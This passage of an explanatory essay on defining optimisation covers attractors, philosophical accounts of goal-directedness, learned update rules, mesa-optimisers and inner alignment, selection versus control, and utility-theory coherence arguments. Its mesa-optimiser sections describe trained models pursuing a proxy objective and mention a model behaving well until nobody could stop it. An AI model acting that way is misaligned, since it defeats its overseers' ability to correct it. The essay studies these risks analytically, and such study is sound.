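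It is still too strong to call the problem solved. *Draft inferring minimizers*, in which Altair begins to apply the idea to trajectories, is only a sketch that separates orderings with a lowest element, such as the integers ranked by absolute value, from those without one, such as the integers in their usual order. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value depends on the programming language. Two observers who use different languages will disagree by no more than some fixed number of bits. That difference hardly matters over thousands of runs, but it can easily outweigh the 10 bits from a single run.

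### Attractors, dummy bits and a metal bar

Description length penalises orderings that fit only one accident. It does much less to exclude attractors such as Flint's target sets, because an attractor has an ordering that works for its whole basin. If a system moves in steps and eventually reaches its target, we can order the states by how many steps each has left, and that number falls by one at every step from anywhere in the basin.

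Many physical systems get closer to a resting state forever without quite arriving, so the number of steps left would be infinite. We can instead add up the squared distance from the resting state over all future time. The total still to come gets smaller as time passes. Take a ball in a valley whose position x changes at rate v and whose velocity v changes at rate −x − v. The ball rolls past the lowest point and back, so x alone doesn't steadily approach zero. But the future total of x² + v² is

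V = 1.5x² + xv + v²

and V falls at the rate x² + v² until the ball is at rest.

Converse Lyapunov theorems extend this to any asymptotically stable resting state, meaning one that trajectories starting nearby stay close to and approach. Under mild conditions on the system's rule, there is a Lyapunov function that falls along every trajectory approaching the resting state, except at the resting state itself. The total squared distance from the resting state along the rest of the trajectory can be infinite if the approach is very slow, in which case a different function of distance is needed. Since anything that settles down in this way has a function that it minimises, finding one doesn't distinguish a guided missile from a door with a spring.

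Flint's comparison between the size of the basin and that of the target set depends on how the system is described, so it doesn't reliably separate strong optimisers from weak ones. Suppose a system with eight possible states always ends up in the same one. The basin is eight times as large as the target set, which counts as 3 bits. If we add ten dummy bits that reset to zero at every step, the basin grows 1,024-fold, to 8,192 states, but the target set still has one member. The comparison now gives 13 bits, although the original part of the system behaves exactly as before.

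If the analyst ignores the dummy bits when defining the target, the target set also grows 1,024-fold and the score returns to 3 bits. With all states equally likely, Yudkowsky's measure also gives 3 or 13 bits, depending on whether the zeros affect the ordering. We can't simply ban such variables, because real programs repeatedly set variables to zero. The reader who raised the problem suggested choosing the simplest description, but doubted that any method would make two observers always agree to within a constant factor.

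Another reader asked about a metal bar that is hotter at one end. Its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern, and does so again if someone briefly heats one end with a match. Flint discusses a similar case, the universe, which is heading for maximum entropy. Flint calls it at most an extremely weak optimising system, because nearly all of its possible states are close to maximum entropy.

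The same answer works for the bar only if we count states finely enough. Suppose a toy bar has 1,000 units of energy, each of which can be in the left or right half. In more than 99.8% of the possible arrangements, the left half holds between 450 and 550 units. If those arrangements are the target set, it contains almost the whole basin, and reaching it counts as about 0.002 bits of optimisation. But if we describe the bar only by the number of units in its left half, the target set contains 101 of the 1,001 possible states, and reaching it counts as 3.3 bits.

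Flint can't just insist on the finer description, because counting microstates led to the objection that no closed physical system reliably moves into a smaller set of states. Using coarser states answered that objection. But if the description is coarse enough for the builders and their house to qualify as an optimising system, the bar can qualify too, so counting states won't distinguish them.

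The toy bar also shows why a definition is too strict if it requires a system to stay near its target forever. If the bar's energy units keep moving at random between the halves, they will eventually all be in the left half again, though this would typically take around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. *Defining optimization* describes ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread over the whole space of states. Under the strict definition, no optimisation could happen in these systems. But physical laws often produce them, and people still optimise within them when they build houses, so a definition has to allow optimisation to be temporary.

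### The marble in the bowl

Philosophers and biologists had argued over similar cases decades earlier, when they tried to define "goal-directed" systems. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies the behaviour of both animals and machines. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else.

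Rosenblueth and colleagues held that a clock isn't purposeful, because its movement has no final condition. A gun isn't purposeful either, because its owner can fire it at random, but a torpedo that seeks its target is. They also held that purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the object's errors.

A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl seems to fail the first test, because its energy comes from whoever lifted it. But a soaring bird also fails, even when it is hunting, because it uses energy from the air. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected to the feedback requirement in 1959 on the grounds that people can search for things that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail, which can't send back signals.

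*Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) describes two later attempts to define goal-directedness by behaviour. Sommerhoff (1950) required a system to modify its behaviour flexibly in order to reach its target. Braithwaite (1953) proposed plasticity, the ability to move towards a goal under a variety of circumstances. Critics repeatedly objected that such definitions admitted too much. For example, a marble in a bowl would count as goal-directed under Braithwaite's definition, because it rolls to the bottom from every side.

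The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the marble. He required both plasticity and persistence, where persistence means that a system adjusts to disturbances that threaten to keep it from its goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) explains that Nagel followed Sommerhoff in adding a third requirement, "orthogonality", which means that the variables governing the system must be able to vary independently.

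Nagel's main example was the body's control of the water in the blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys remove water from the blood, and the muscles release water into it. The laws of physics alone don't tie the kidneys' rate of work to the amount of water in the blood, and in a diseased body one can change without the other. The force on a marble in a bowl, by contrast, follows directly from the marble's position.

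It is less clear which variables have to be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries six versions of the condition and finds a problem with each.

| Condition | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore it | Admits a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it |
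| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | Leaves out the kidneys and muscles, which each respond only to the blood |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing ones | Leaves out most working goal-directed systems, because they match one to the other |
| The same, apart from any balance the system itself brings about | Admits the marble, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance |
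| The link from disturbance to correction is not simple and direct | Admits a pendulum with enough pointless machinery |

Bedau imagines hanging one pendulum from another, powering a magnet from a distant waterfall and making the length of a rubber band depend on traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The resulting system is very complicated, but no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum.

The fifth condition was Nagel's own revision. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces its steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so their normal relationship comes from how the machine is built and not from physical law alone. But the force that returns a marble to the centre of a bowl also depends on how the bowl is built. Nagel's distinction therefore depends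 on which facts we count as laws and which as part of the system's structure.

Nagel partly accepted this. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012), he required variables to be independent only relative to the known laws of nature, and saw this as an honest admission about the state of science. In 1961 he had already left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis, noting that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed.

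Bedau concludes that goal-directedness also requires value. If an animal had a marble and bowl as an organ of balance, the marble would roll as before, but it would now be part of a goal-directed system because its behaviour would benefit the animal. This may be a good account of purpose, but it describes steering poorly, because a guided missile steers towards its target in the same way whether or not hitting it would benefit anyone.

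Lee and McShea measure persistence and plasticity rather than look for a line between systems that are goal-directed and those that aren't. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards its goal after a disturbance, and plasticity by comparing the length of its path with that of a direct route. They apply both measures to bacteria following a chemical and to a person following heat. They say explicitly that these scores can't by themselves show whether a system is goal-directed. A marble that rolled straight to the bottom of its bowl would presumably score very well.

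### Five filters compared

More recent proposals try to exclude the unwanted cases in four ways, while Altair prefers to accept many of them. Each approach gets something right, but none matches ordinary judgements about every case.

| Approach | A case it handles | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with what would happen without the system | A cock that crows before dawn gets no credit for the sunrise | The liver counts as maximising income |
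| Test it in many environments | A bottle cap can't respond to a hole in the bottle | A cork passes by rising to the surface in a calm pond or a stormy sea |
| Look for a tiny change that gives it a new target | A ball in a steep valley has no such change | A robot fails if it stores many copies of its goal and repairs any that differ |
| Ask whether a goal gives the shortest useful description | Random coin flips have no short goal | A square-root program fails if its update rule predicts it just as briefly |
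| Accept simple attractors and study agents separately | A ball and a metal bar need no special exclusion | A guard that keeps everything as it is doesn't move up an ordering |

Testing bottle caps in many environments is a good way to distinguish an ordinary one from a superintelligent one with manufacturing arms, which one of Filan's readers imagined. Both keep water in a bottle that is left alone on a shelf, but only the second would do so while people were trying to remove the cap. The test is less useful for simple objects like a cork, which can be very reliable without responding intelligently to anything.

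Flint offered retargetability as a way to compare optimising systems, not as a condition for being one, and the cases suggest that this was wise. A robot with a well-protected goal is hard to retarget, but the protection makes it a more reliable optimiser. A very shallow dish is easy to retarget. If its surface is part of a sphere with a radius of 100 metres, tilting it by a tenth of a degree moves a marble's resting place by about 17 centimetres.

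The fourth approach goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so predicts it well. Orseau, McGill and Legg turned this into a calculation in their 2018 paper "Agents and Devices". They describe a device by how its outputs depend on its inputs and an agent by what it optimises, then use Bayes' rule to find which kind of description is more probable given the system's behaviour.

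Suppose a toy car drives to the right, where there is a lamp. "Always drives right" and "tries to reach the lamp" both explain this. If someone moves the lamp to the left and the car turns round, only the second explanation still fits. But a device can respond to inputs, so "steers towards the brighter side" also fits and is about as short. The choice between these two descriptions then depends mostly on how probable each kind of description was to begin with. This is tolerable for a toy car, which is a borderline case anyway, but more worrying for a program that everyone agrees is an optimisation algorithm, because Filan wanted a definition that people could apply to source code before running it.

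Altair accepts that balls rolling into basins are optimising, and treats agents as a more complicated subclass to study later. Dovetail makes the same division and describes agents as especially dangerous because, unlike a ball, they are "trying" to make changes. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished essay, however, rejects any notion of optimisation that includes a ball rolling downhill, unless there is a good theoretical reason for it or evidence that it is useful.

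Nagel similarly objected to counting every system that tends towards equilibrium as goal-directed, because the term would then apply to nearly every process and so be superfluous. Altair's definition has less of this problem because it still excludes some systems. For example, an ideal frictionless pendulum returns to its starting state on every swing, so it can't keep moving up any ordering of its states throughout the cycle.

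Bedau adds that if we count every equilibrium system as goal-directed, we have to say that a faulty one is directed towards the wrong goal. A thermostat with a broken sensor that keeps a house at 30°C would have 30°C as its goal. This correctly describes where the thermostat is steering the temperature, though it sounds wrong as an account of what the thermostat is for.

Accepting attractors as optimisers leaves the hardest distinction to a future definition of agents. The reviewer of *The ground of optimization* who held that agency also requires learning argued that optimisation alone is too broad a basis for thinking about risks from AI, because bacteria optimise for infection and runaway global warming optimises for higher temperatures, and each needs a very different solution.

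## Learned optimisers and the definition by internal search

"Learned optimiser" has two meanings. Machine learning researchers usually mean a trained update rule, which adjusts a network's parameters and is learned in training instead of designed by a person. Alignment researchers often mean a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches. A trained update rule does the same job as gradient descent. A mesa-optimiser could have any job, such as playing chess or moving a robot, and would optimise because that helps with the job.

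### Update rules that come from training

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the usual formula for each update with a small neural network g, which has parameters φ of its own:

θ_next = θ + g(slope at θ, φ)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the network the rule is training. To find a good φ, they ran the rule on many practice problems, added up the objective's value after every step, and adjusted φ by gradient descent to reduce the average total. A user cares only about the final value, but if the total included only that value, only the last step of each run would provide information for training the rule.

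The simplest version has one trainable number, the step size φ. Suppose the practice problems are to minimise ½cx² for c = 1 and c = 3, starting from x = 1 and taking one step. The slope is cx, so the step leads to x = 1 − φc. The two final values add up to ½(1 − φ)² + (3/2)(1 − 3φ)², which is lowest when φ is 5/14, or about 0.36. Repeated steps with this φ also converge to the minimum on any new problem with c between 0 and 5.6. At c = 6, however, each step multiplies x by about −1.14, so x grows in magnitude without limit.

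The rule in the 2016 paper was more flexible because it had a memory of past slopes, but it had the same kind of weakness. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, where it did better than several hand-designed rules, including Adam, a popular rule that adapts the step for each parameter using averages of past slopes. The trained rule still did better when the network had twice as many units or a second hidden layer, but it failed when the researchers changed the function each unit applies to its input.

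One response was to train on far more problems. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) reported that their rule, VeLO, was more than 16 times as fast as Adam with a tuned step size on over 14% of benchmark tasks. Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that VeLO must be given the number of steps in a run in advance. VeLO also did not generalise to tasks with more than 600 million parameters.

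Later rules needed much less training. The rule in *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) was trained for 4.5 GPU-hours, using only small networks that classify images of 8 by 8 pixels. It rescales every update to a standard size and leaves the step size to the user, so it has less task-specific behaviour to learn. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than its training tasks, and outperformed both VeLO and a well-tuned version of Adam.

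*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) improves the practice runs. If every run starts from random parameters, the rule keeps repeating early steps it already handles well, whereas most failures come later, after small errors have built up. The method saves the point where a run reached its lowest loss and starts some later runs from there. At first, the rule also imitates a hand-designed one, and the method gradually phases out the imitation. The improved Celo2 beat Muon, a strong recent hand-designed rule, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still better at 1.3 billion.

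In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026), Choi, Maulana and Jung reduced the training compute to 0.87 GPU-hours. Their network chooses how to weight averages of past slopes, using the same weights for a group of up to 256 parameters rather than calculating a separate update for each one. On 12 unfamiliar tasks, it did 5.3% better on average than Adam at its standard settings, compared with 4.5% for VeLO. For the language models, Adam still trained the input and output layers. On a larger language model with 110 million parameters, the final performance of this combination matched that of Adam alone.

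Researchers have also trained rules for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Oh et al. (2025) used a network to define the loss that each agent minimises, trained many agents with it in different environments, and adjusted the network to improve their performance. A rule trained on 57 Atari games could train agents in environments not used in its training, and it matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks.

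A trained update rule running on a new problem is an iterative solver, so it fits the broad senses of optimisation as gradient descent does. Its basin of attraction depends on its practice problems, as the example with c = 6 shows. Hubinger and colleagues mention such systems only to exclude them. They call the process that produces these systems meta-optimisation, because the designers set optimising as the task. In mesa-optimisation, the designers set a different task, and training finds a model that optimises because doing so improves its performance on that task.

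### The parts of the mesa-optimiser definition

For Hubinger and colleagues, an optimiser must search through a set of candidates, such as possible outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score highly on an objective. That objective must be explicitly represented within the system.

A trained network that moves a robot through mazes might generate several routes, predict where each one leads, and take one that ends at a door. Another network might have learned to follow the left-hand wall until the camera shows something red. Both could reach the door in every training maze, but only the first is a mesa-optimiser. The term refers to the whole trained network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

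Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and distinguish three objectives. In their example, every door in the training mazes is red.

| Objective | What it is | In the maze example |
|---|---|---|
| Base objective | The criterion that training uses to choose between models | Reach a door |
| Mesa-objective | The criterion that the trained model uses to choose between its options | Possibly "reach a door", possibly "reach something red" |
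| Behavioural objective | The objective that an ideal observer would infer from what the model does | Either one, until the doors and the red objects are in different places |

If the doors in a new maze are blue and other objects are red, a robot with the second mesa-objective will competently go to the wrong place. Training has finished by then, so the base objective no longer affects what the robot does. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

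They use evolution to illustrate the difference between being optimised and being an optimiser. Plants carry out heuristics that natural selection has tuned, so under this definition they are optimised but not optimisers. Humans are both, because they also search for plans that meet their own criteria. Someone who decides not to have children can be optimising very well for those criteria while doing badly by the criterion evolution selects for.

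Either the training process or the trained model can do the work of finding good actions. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two with a simple model. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation, and the environment has N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Giving the model the ability to apply x bits by itself in any situation uses up f(x) bits of training, and the rest goes on tuning its responses to particular situations. The total for each situation is then

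(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, let P be 200 and let each bit of search ability require 20 bits of training. If training puts everything into tuned responses, each of the N situations gets 200/N bits. If it puts everything into search, each gets 10. Tuned responses are better when there are five situations (40 bits each, against 10), and search is better when there are 100 (10 bits each, against 2). Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but it helps to explain why simple rules are enough for noughts and crosses, while the best chess programs search.

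### Why Hubinger and colleagues chose an internal definition

Defining optimisers by their internals can help predict what training will produce, even though training mostly rewards behaviour. Hubinger told Daniel Filan, the host of the AI risk podcast AXRP, that behaviour in training can't distinguish models that will act differently later. The robot that goes to doors and the robot that goes to red things get identical training scores. Which of them training produces must therefore depend on training's other tendencies, such as a preference for simple models, and these act on how a model works inside. Hubinger argued that to estimate how often training will produce an optimiser, one has to know what an optimiser looks like internally and how simple it is.

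This is a good reason to study mesa-optimisers, but it doesn't show that they are the only trained systems that matter. Hubinger's own example of a system the definition leaves out is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It clearly behaved as if it were trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that it worked mainly by heuristics, with little search and no coherent objective inside. He accepted that the definition doesn't cover every model worth worrying about. According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

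Identifying which objective a system represents can also be hard. Filan described a maze program with a variable called "my_utility", which measures the length of a path, and another called "my_maximizer", which finds the minimum because of a programming mistake. The program reliably takes the shortest path. Hubinger replied that its mesa-objective is the negative of what the label suggests, so an investigator has to find out what the parts do rather than rely on their apparent labels.

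Filan then raised the harder case of searches that don't find the best option. If we infer the objective from what a search achieves, an imperfect search counts as a perfect search for something else. We could infer it from the scores instead, but then we need to know which numbers inside the system are the scores. That can be unclear, as in Flint's square-root program, whose updates use the objective's slope but never its value. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms that work this way as optimisers, so "explicitly represented" has to include objectives that are present only through their slopes.

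### Selection and control

Demski objected that the 2019 definition includes selection, where a system can discard options it has tried, but leaves out control, where it gets only one path. The difference affects how we measure optimisation. A program that builds and scores candidate designs contains both the options and a way of scoring them, so we can compare its output with a random option. For a heat-seeking missile, we have to decide which other paths it could have taken, and may also have to infer what it is aiming for.

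*Selection vs Control* goes through a series of systems, starting with the bottle cap.

| System | Responds to feedback | Represents a target | Models its surroundings | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Plant | Yes | Not in any obvious place | No | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | In a simple way | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

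Only the chess program meets the 2019 definition. Demski thought that systems become agent-like somewhere earlier in the series, and regarded a plant as a much more powerful kind of optimiser than a bottle cap. Excluding the missile is particularly awkward, because it can track its target with a model and calculate how to hit it. But if it uses a formula instead of comparing options, it has no mesa-objective under this definition.

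Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control precise. Perfect feedback about each option doesn't separate them, because training a neural network is selection even though its feedback is noisy, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. It also isn't enough that trying one option doesn't affect the others. A gambler choosing between slot machines meets this condition, but Demski classes this as control because the gambler wins or loses money on every pull. An engineer testing the same machines with free credits would be selecting.

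The engineer cares only about the final choice, whereas the gambler cares about every result along the way. Demski thought this was the best definition so far, but rejected it because natural selection is obviously selection even though it never produces a final result.

### One process inside another

A chess program uses selection to control its side of a game, because it searches in memory before each irrevocable move. Demski compares the difference between doing well in the search and doing well in the game to that between a map and its territory.

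Selection can take place in the territory or in a map of it. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* uses the example of finding a particular rock in a pile by its weight. One can test the rocks directly on a balance, or weigh them all, record the weights in a spreadsheet and search that. The spreadsheet can be reused for other questions, but it adds sources of error, such as typing mistakes or mixed-up rocks, whereas the direct search requires only a working balance. The word "internally" in the 2019 definition restricts optimisers to systems that search in a map.

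Control and selection can also nest in the opposite order. Engineers may test thousands of robot controllers in simulation before keeping one, and natural selection produced animals that steer themselves. A search algorithm also contains a control problem. Each candidate takes time to evaluate, and the algorithm can't get that time back, so it has to choose well which candidate to try next. Some algorithms build a model of where good candidates are likely to be, and a few search that model to decide what to test.

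Demski is unsure whether selection and control are different kinds of system, because people can analyse either one in the other's terms. Someone who asks how a newly trained network will do on unseen data is judging its training as they would a controller, as a single attempt that has to succeed. Conversely, a decision theorist may describe a controller in terms of beliefs, options and goals, whether or not it contains them.

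The doubt seems right about the labels, since one can correctly describe a chess program either way. But some of the difference is in the systems themselves. Anyone who examines a chess program closely enough will find moves that it evaluated and rejected. A simple thermostat contains no rejected alternatives, even if we describe it as choosing between heating and not heating.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

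Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, draws a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimisation works out an answer from scratch for each new input. Amortised optimisation learns a mapping from inputs to good answers, then applies it to each new input. Learning the mapping can take a lot of computation, but this is spread over every later use, hence "amortised".

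Square roots illustrate the difference between direct and amortised methods. The ancient method of repeatedly averaging an estimate with the number divided by that estimate is direct, because it starts again for each number. An amortised method might start from two known roots, 1 for the number 1 and 2 for the number 4, and fit a straight line through them, which gives (n + 2)/3 as the root of n. This formula takes almost no work to apply and is fairly close for 2, giving 1.33 instead of 1.41, but it is far off for 100, giving 34 instead of 10.

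Millidge notes that practical systems often combine the two. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, uses trained networks to suggest promising moves and evaluate positions, and this makes its search far more efficient. Similarly, the line can supply a starting guess for the ancient method. Starting from 1.33 instead of 1 saves one update in finding the root of 2. Four updates bring even the line's bad guess of 34 for the root of 100 to 10.001.

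With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best answer, but an amortised optimiser would still only learn the pattern of answers in its training data, as accurately as that data allows. For example, a network trained to predict amateur chess moves would become better at predicting them, including the mistakes, but would not become a perfect player.

Millidge thinks this probably makes amortised systems safer, because their behaviour should stay closer to what they have already done. A direct optimiser that gets more computing power can suddenly choose something quite different. It is plausible that amortised systems would surprise us less, but less plausible that they would do less harm. The answer of 34, for example, is badly wrong even though it continues the line's earlier pattern exactly.

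In Millidge's terms, a mesa-optimiser is a direct optimiser formed inside an amortised one. Training searches for a mapping from inputs to good answers, and the best mapping it finds may work by solving each problem afresh. Trained update rules also combine direct and amortised optimisation. Training determines in advance how the rule turns gradients into parameter updates, but each run still computes new parameters for each new network.

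Millidge considered powerful search unlikely inside a single pass through the networks of the time, because each pass has a fixed length and can't loop or branch as a tree search does. Search could still form across several passes if the model can read what it wrote earlier. Millidge saw early attempts to make language models reason step by step as a basic form of direct optimisation. Models now commonly write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the fixed length of each pass limits search much less than it did.

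### What counts as search in a neural network

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that there was no general and precise definition of an optimiser. They expected mesa-optimisers to be hard to recognise, both for this reason and because researchers could tell little about the insides of networks. Their definition is easiest to apply to something like a written program, in which one part lists candidates, another scores them and a third keeps the best. A trained network is a large set of multiplications and additions, which may not divide into such parts.

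An image classifier shows how easily the definition can become too broad. It scores perhaps a thousand labels and outputs the one with the highest score. This process has candidates, scores and a choice, but Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers in general do no optimising. One could reply that the scores are just the classifier's answer, and don't measure what would happen if it gave each label.

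That reply is hard to apply to game-playing networks that estimate the final score for each available move and make the move with the highest estimate. The estimates are evaluations of consequences, but the network may have learned them from past games without looking ahead at all. If this counts as search, then search can consist of just comparing one number per move. If it doesn't, we have to say how much looking ahead is enough.

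The definition can also become too narrow if it only counts comparing complete candidates as search. Someone planning a trip to an island may first notice that the only way there is the Friday ferry, then arrange everything else around it without ever comparing two complete plans. A network could narrow down its options in a similar way, and an investigator looking for a list of complete candidates would wrongly conclude that it wasn't searching.

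A workable definition probably has to rely on which changes inside the network would change its output. If a network compares routes by predicted length, altering the prediction for one route should change which route it takes, and giving it a different criterion should redirect it across many mazes. This excludes scores that a network calculates and then ignores. The boundary is still not sharp, because a set of heuristics can also respond to a few such changes.

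### Searching without steering, and steering without searching

A model can search well and still fail to move the world towards its objective. Suppose a warehouse robot compares 1,024 routes to a loading bay and picks the one that is shortest on its internal map. If the routes are equally likely under the baseline, this choice scores 10 bits. But someone has bricked up a doorway on that route since the map was made, so the robot doesn't deliver its parcel.

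More searching can make the result worse. A robot that considered only its four most familiar routes might have missed the apparent shortcut and reached its destination. An accurate search based on wrong beliefs can also reliably steer the world in the wrong direction. Alice, for example, destroyed paintings by pressing a button that all her evidence indicated would create them.

The reverse case, steering without internal search, is more common. A thermostat that raises a room from 15°C to 20°C moves it up an ordering that ranks temperatures by their closeness to 20°C, and a growing plant reaches its full size from many starting conditions, but neither compares options. Demski warned that a trained model could also be severely misaligned without any internal search, by powerfully steering towards something harmful. Such a model wouldn't explicitly plan to behave well until nobody could stop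 it, but its steering could still cause the harm.

So neither concept contains the other if the state is that of the outside world. Altair's claim that mesa-optimisers are a special case of optimisation needs a different state, which we can find inside the model. Suppose the model considers four plans, which score 3, 7, 5 and 9 on its mesa-objective, and remembers the best so far. The score of the plan it is considering rises, falls and rises again, but the score of the remembered plan goes 3, 7, 7, 9 and never falls.

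If the plan that scores 9 comes first, the remembered score starts at 9 and never improves. To find an improvement, the analyst has to start earlier, when the memory is empty, and rank an empty memory below every plan. A network that scores all four plans at once doesn't keep a best score so far, so it can only go directly from having no answer to having one, as the algebraic solver does.

With these choices, every completed search moves up an ordering, so the inclusion claim is true. But this ordering is as permissive as the one that let the algebraic solver qualify, and we can't infer from it whether the warehouse robot will deliver its parcels.

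Flint's definition is harder to satisfy, even inside the model. Suppose the model considers plans that score 9, 3, 7 and 5, in that order, and someone replaces the remembered plan with the second one just after the model has considered it. The search will end with the plan that scores 7, because it has already passed the best plan and won't return to it. If the robot instead updates its map whenever it meets an unexpected wall and then searches again, it can recover from both a corrupted plan and a blocked doorway. The robot and the warehouse then form an optimising system whose target is delivered parcels, as long as some route to the loading bay is still open.

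## Utility maximisers and what a utility function adds

A robot choosing between routes of known length needs only a ranking of them. If obstacles might block some of the routes, it has to compare gambles, and a ranking of the possible outcomes may not be enough. A utility maximiser handles such choices by giving each outcome a number and picking the action with the highest average, weighted by the probability it assigns to each outcome.

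### Where an ordering runs out

In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair imagines five states, ranked from A (the worst) to E (the best), and an agent that starts in C. One action has a 30% chance of leading to B and otherwise leads to D. Another has a 40% chance of leading to A and otherwise leads to E. As with the bold and steady robots earlier, the ordering alone doesn't determine which action is better.

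Evenly spaced utilities, from 0 for A to 4 for E, give a tie:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.4

If E is worth 4.1 instead, the second action comes to 2.46 and the agent should take it. If E is worth 3.9, the second action comes to 2.34 and the agent should take the first. The ordering of the five states is the same in all three cases.

Some gambles can be compared without a utility function. A 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of E is better than a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, because it is at least as likely to reach each rank or higher. Altair's two actions can't be compared this way, because the first is more likely to reach at least B but only the second can reach E.

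One reader objected that an agent only has to act, so it could choose between the two actions at random. The agent loses little by doing this when the actions are nearly equal in value. But if E is worth 100, the second action is worth 60, and an agent that tosses a coin gives up half the difference on average.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between gambles fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, lists the axioms, which in plain words are:

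| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
| Independence | If X is better than Y, then a chance of X with Z otherwise is better than the same chance of Y with Z otherwise |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse than Y |

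Someone breaks Continuity if they refuse to accept any risk of death, however tiny, to turn one dollar into two. An agent that ranks gambles by their worst outcome breaks Independence. It prefers D to B, but it is indifferent between a coin toss for D or A and a coin toss for B or A, because A is the worst outcome of both.

The numbers come from the agent's own preferences. Suppose we give A a utility of 0 and E a utility of 4. If the agent is indifferent between D for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of E and a 25% chance of A, then D has a utility of 0.75 × 4 = 3. The choice of 0 and 4 was arbitrary, which is why a utility function has no natural zero or unit.

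According to *On The Independence Axiom*, the other three axioms are relatively uncontroversial, and a very large part of the result depends on Independence. This axiom makes the value of a gamble linear in its probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from A to E always adds 0.04, whatever else the gamble contains. Without it, an agent can still rank gambles consistently, but there may be no utility function whose expected value gives that ranking.

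The theorem is about an agent's preferences, not how it reaches them. Five outcomes can be combined into infinitely many gambles, and five numbers are enough to summarise how the agent would choose between any two of these gambles. But a clerk who looks up every answer in a rule book could satisfy all four axioms without calculating expected utilities. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that "representation" in such theorems means that a mathematical objective fits the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, require a mesa-optimiser to represent its objective internally.

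### Every policy maximises something

We can easily find a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour if the function may depend on everything that has happened. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) describes how to build one from the agent's policy, meaning what it would do after any possible history. The function gives one point at each step if the agent does what its policy prescribes, and zero otherwise. Even a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises the function built from its own policy.

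The construction needs a small change when an agent's actions can end its run. Suppose the policy is to work for one step and switch off at the second, which earns two points. A robot that stays on at the second step loses that step's point but could collect many more later. If the function gives no points from the first departure from the policy onward, staying on earns only one point in total, and the policy is optimal again.

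An analyst can fit an ordering to a single trajectory in much the same way. Shah's version covers everything the agent would do in any situation, so watching more of its behaviour can't refute it. The axioms can't refute it either if the world is deterministic and the outcomes are whole histories. Independence and Continuity are about probabilities, and any set of choices between histories that occur only once is trivially transitive.

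Shah concludes that we can't infer that an agent has goals from the fact that some utility function fits its behaviour. His other examples are an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A" and one that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Either agent could have an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but points out that this is a fact about what people would build and doesn't follow from the theorem.

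The same point affects a common argument for AI risk, that a superintelligent maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose the function wrongly assigns maximum utility to one history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but maximising it would not be catastrophic. The argument is about functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as what people care about, and such functions already describe something like a goal.

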